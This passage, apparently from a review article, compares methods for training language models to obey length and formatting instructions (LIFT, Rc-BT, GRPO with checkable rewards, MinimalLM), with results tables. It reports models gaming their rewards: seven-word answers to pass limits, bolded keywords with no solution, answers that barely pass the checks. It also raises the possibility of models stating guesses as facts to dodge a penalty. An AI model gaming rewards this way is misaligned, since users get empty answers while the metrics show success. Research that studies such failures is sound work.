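| Llama-2-70B, DPO | 60.7% | 65.8% | 211 → 216 |
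| Llama-2-70B, R-DPO | 48.6% | 45.0% | 187 → 178 |
| Llama-2-70B, LIFT | 65.7% | 7.1% | 220 → 151 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, DPO | 66.8% | 15.1% | 218 → 135 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat, LIFT | 75.9% | 2.7% | 242 → 140 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | 86.5% | 7.1% | 308 → 143 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LIFT | 85.1% | 3.1% | 285 → 161 |

LIFT trained the first model to follow length limits without making its default answers shorter. Stating the limit reduced the odds of an overlong answer by a factor of about 25 after LIFT, but only 1.2 after R-DPO. For Llama-2-70B-Chat, the factor was about 113 after LIFT and about 11 after DPO.

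When the researchers cut the length limits by 90%, Llama-2-70B's violation rate rose to nearly 100% under ordinary DPO and followed a similar trend under R-DPO, but stayed below 10% with LIFT. Most of the training limits were between 50 and 300 words, while nearly all of the tightest test limits were below 50, so the LIFT model usually stayed within limits shorter than most of those it was trained on.

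But a low violation rate doesn't mean the answers were useful. In one of the paper's examples, a LIFT model has a limit of 20 words to help someone improve their handwriting. It replies in 12 words that it would be happy to help, but gives no advice. With a limit of 40, it gives some real tips in 31 words.

The Llama-2-70B model's win rate on prompts with length limits rose from 4.6% with DPO to 13.6% with LIFT, but overlong answers lose automatically in this test. Among answers that met the limit, the win rate was about 13% with DPO and 15% with LIFT, so nearly all of the gain came from obeying the limit more often. Quality changed little on prompts without limits, where LIFT shifted the four models' ordinary win rates by between −3.1 and +1.3 points compared with DPO, and their length-controlled win rates by between −2.8 and +2.3 points.

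### Comparing one answer under two prompts

Cai and colleagues' ordinary reward models performed at chance on word limits. They proposed a response-conditioned Bradley-Terry method (Rc-BT), which instead trains on pairs that have the same answer but different prompts.

For an answer y_w that labellers preferred, the method adds a limit that the answer breaks, turning the original prompt x into x¹. The answer should score lower under x¹ than under x. For a rejected answer y_l, it adds a limit that the answer meets, giving x², and the answer should score higher under x² than under x. The reward model also trains on the original pairs, so the full loss is

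loss = ordinary preference loss − log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x¹, y_w)) − λ log σ(r(x², y_l) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over the training examples. Here σ is the logistic function, and λ sets the weight of the comparisons that use rejected answers.

Suppose the 200-word answer scores 2.0 with no limit and the 100-word answer scores 1.5. A limit of 150 words should lower the first score and raise the second. If each moves by one point, the short answer scores 2.5 and the long one 1.0 under the limit, while the long one still scores higher without it. Each of the two new terms adds a penalty of 0.31, compared with 0.69 if the limit had no effect on the score.

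Each new comparison has the same answer on both sides, so the reward model cannot rely on the answer's length and content alone and has to learn how the answer relates to the instruction. When Cai and colleagues left out either of the two kinds of comparison, accuracy on word limits fell to between 33% and 46%. A model trained without the rejected-answer comparisons gave lower scores whenever the prompt had a limit, even when the answer met it.

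With both kinds, the six reward models picked the answer within the limit 85% to 93% of the time. That is about as good as LIFT-plus, in which Cai and colleagues extended LIFT to cover minimum as well as maximum lengths.

The researchers separately tested how well reward models judge content. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each test pair so that the better answer was longer in one version and shorter in the other. A reward model that judged by length alone would therefore be right half the time. Ordinary reward models were right 54% to 61% of the time, ODIN 56% to 68%, and Rc-BT 70% to 73%. Twenty volunteers checked samples of these pairs and agreed with the labels in 90.5% of cases.

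### Does learning the limit harm quality?

Cai and colleagues write in an ICLR 2026 poster that standard training on length instructions often makes models overfit to length at the expense of quality. Their evidence from reward models is weaker than this suggests. Of the four reward models they trained on three variants of LIFT-plus, only one clearly lost accuracy on content. Two stayed about the same, and one improved slightly.

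Their evidence from trained chatbots is much more striking. The table shows results on AlpacaEval prompts with upper limits averaging 180 words. The last column gives the share of answers that GPT-4o judged better than those of the model before preference training on this data. Ties don't count as wins.

| Starting model and training | Within the limit | Average words | Judged better |
|---|---|---|---|
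| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 13.6% | 424 | 35.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, R-DPO | 27.7% | 519 | 47.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LIFT-plus | 98.8% | 7 | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Rc-BT | 94.5% | 119 | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO | 87.7% | 150 | 43.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R-DPO | 87.0% | 151 | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LIFT-plus | 100% | 35 | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rc-BT | 100% | 90 | 64.7% |

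The first LIFT-plus model had learned to write about seven words whenever it saw an upper limit, which would look like success if only violations were counted. When the prompt set a minimum instead, the same model wrote 664 words on average and again lost most comparisons. This is roughly what would happen if the model responded to the type of limit and mostly ignored both the number and the question.

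The original LIFT models didn't behave this way. Their answers to prompts with limits averaged 140 to 161 words and were about as good as those of DPO models. LIFT-plus adds minimum lengths to the training pairs, and the two studies also trained different models. The original researchers chose when to stop training partly by win rate on prompts with limits, which would have ruled out a version that wrote seven-word answers. LIFT's pairs therefore seem to allow this failure but not guarantee it, and developers can catch it by checking quality as well as length violations.

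GPT-4o was told to favour concise answers when judging, which may have helped Rc-BT against the wordier DPO models but can't explain why LIFT-plus lost so badly. Rc-BT also shortened default answers, from an average of 436 words to 202 for the first Llama model, so some of its higher compliance comes from writing less in general. But stating a limit cut the average further, to 119 words, so the model had also learned to respond to the instruction. Cai and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

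### Rewards from instructions that a program can check

A program can count words, sentences or bullet points, so developers can also reward obedience directly, without preference pairs. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) combined ordinary requests with up to six checkable constraints, such as a maximum number of sentences. The researchers used GRPO to train models with a reward for each constraint met. To test whether the models also got better at following new kinds of constraint, they built IFBench, a benchmark with 58 kinds not in the training data.

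The table follows the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model through several kinds of training.

| Version of Tülu 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After DPO and checkable rewards | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After DPO, checkable rewards and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The first two rows help test the popular explanation because they compare one model before and after preference training. DPO raised the model's scores on both tests of explicit instructions, which shows that preference training can make a model more obedient. But these tests cover much more than length, and developers can choose preference data that teaches instruction-following, so the result doesn't rule out preference training in general as a cause of the problem.

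Training with checkable rewards then raised the model's score on IFEval's length instructions from 68.6 to 89.3. Starting from the DPO version of Tülu 3 and using the same prompts and constraints, GRPO with these rewards gave an IFEval score of 89.7, compared with 79.7 for further DPO.

But its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 12 points. In one example, a user asks a mathematics question about a flower shop and requires the answer to include certain keywords and contain at least 972 words. The trained model repeats the keywords in bold without solving the problem. To discourage this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. An answer that earns a positive reward from the checks gains 1 point if the reward model scores it above 7, roughly the average, and otherwise loses 0.5. This restored most of the lost quality but erased most of the improvement on IFBench. If the added reward model gives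 long answers higher scores, it could also bring back the original bias.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure in *LIFT*, which is unrelated to length-instruction fine-tuning despite its name. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints, and its median answer on separate test prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, then to 18 with longer training. The reward had meanwhile reached its maximum. Some answers contained little more than the words needed to pass the checks.

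Their alternative also rewards content. Each prompt specifies a document with several sections, and a language model scores whether each section covers what it should. Training on these prompts avoided the collapse in length, even when the prompts had the same simple format as the earlier ones. On two outside benchmarks, the content-based training raised scores by less than 1 point, while training on checkable constraints alone lowered them by 0.8 and 1.8 points. These differences are small, so the collapse in length is better evidence that a reward for following instructions must also depend on whether the answer fulfills the request.

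Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VerIF*, likewise combined program checks with a language-model judge. They trained two models on about 22,000 examples and report that the models followed instructions better, including constraints that were not in the training data, with no loss of general ability.

Training only on length can make a model worse at following other instructions. *LARFT* (2026) reports that plain reinforcement learning on length instructions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's IFEval score from 85.9 to 73.4. The supervised methods it tested became much less accurate at short lengths but maintained or improved their performance on long texts. The paper suggests that long examples may have dominated their training.

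### Stopping a model sooner without training it

Developers can also shorten answers while the model is writing. The obvious way is to cut the text off at a limit, but this often removes something the user needs. Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Say Less, Mean Better*, describe MinimalLM, which first instructs the model to give a complete answer in about 200 words. If the answer runs long, it then makes the token that ends the answer more likely:

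new stop score = old stop score + gate × uncertainty factor × 1.1 × length factor × gap

The gap is the difference between the scores of the model's highest-scoring next token and the stop token. The length factor rises from 0 to 1 as the answer approaches the model's typical length, and the uncertainty factor depends on the model's uncertainty about its next token. Once the number multiplying the gap reaches 1, the two scores are equal. The gate is 1 at the end of a sentence or a closed block of code and 0 elsewhere, so this adjustment can't end an answer halfway through a sentence.

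The researchers tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 330 questions. They had another language model score the answers out of 10 without showing it which method had produced them.

| Method | Fewer tokens | Quality | Judged incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | – | 8.42 | 14.7% |
| Instruction only | 45.3% | 8.07 | 22.0% |
| Stopping rule and gate only | 19.8% | 8.22 | 21.7% |
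| MinimalLM | 47.6% | 8.04 | 23.4% |

Cutting the unmodified answers to MinimalLM's length gave a quality score of only 6.46, or 6.82 after trimming them back to the last complete sentence. Writing a short answer from the start therefore works much better than cutting off a long one. But the instruction to answer briefly did almost as well alone as the whole system, so it accounts for most of MinimalLM's advantage over truncation. The judge's figures for incomplete answers are less reliable, because its ratings matched people's only weakly on whether an answer had left something out.

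The stopping rule takes effect only after about 380 tokens, or roughly 290 words, so it wouldn't help someone who wants two sentences. The 200-word target can lengthen a short answer, as when one model's answer to a mathematics question grew from 183 tokens to 260. The instruction cut 17.5% of tokens for Mistral-7B and 68.4% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model.

### From word limits to "be brief"

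The original LIFT study stated every limit in the same sentence, changing only the number. Its researchers acknowledge that they didn't test other phrasings, such as "Keep the response under 100 words", or minimum lengths. LIFT's effect on how well a model follows a plain "be brief" is therefore untested, as is Rc-BT's.

Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments give mixed, indirect evidence on whether models trained on other constraints would also obey "be brief". The gains on IFBench show that training on some constraints can help with unfamiliar ones. But models trained on one range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, and tested on another, such as 1 to 20, did consistently worse than models trained on the tested range. Leaving length constraints out of training also lowered the overall IFEval score more than leaving out most other types. Skill at following instructions seems to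 transfer only partly, so developers who want models to obey "be brief" should probably include that request in training.

Training pairs are harder to build for a request like "be brief" than for a numerical limit. If the limit is 150 words, a program can rank a 200-word answer below one that fits. "Be brief" sets no threshold, and always preferring the shorter answer would teach a model to reply in only a few words. Someone has to judge whether the longer answer's extra content is worth its length. Such a request may also need less special training, since Cai and colleagues say that models already respond to words such as "concise". They cite earlier work for this and did not test it themselves.

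Formatting is easier to check, because a program can detect bullet points or bold text. Pyatkin and colleagues used checkable rewards to raise the Tülu model's score on IFBench's formatting instructions from 35.2 to 64.3. That score combines several kinds of request, so it doesn't show whether the model became better at leaving out bullet points when a user wants plain paragraphs. Cai and colleagues also applied Rc-BT to formatting, and their reward models became 3 to 7 points better at picking the correct answer to multiple-choice questions when the formatting varied. This shows that formatting misled them less, but the test didn't measure obedience to formatting requests.

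None of these studies trained models on requests for blunt answers. A program could penalise phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", but a model could avoid the penalty by stating guesses as facts. A better reward would also have to check whether the doubt was justified.
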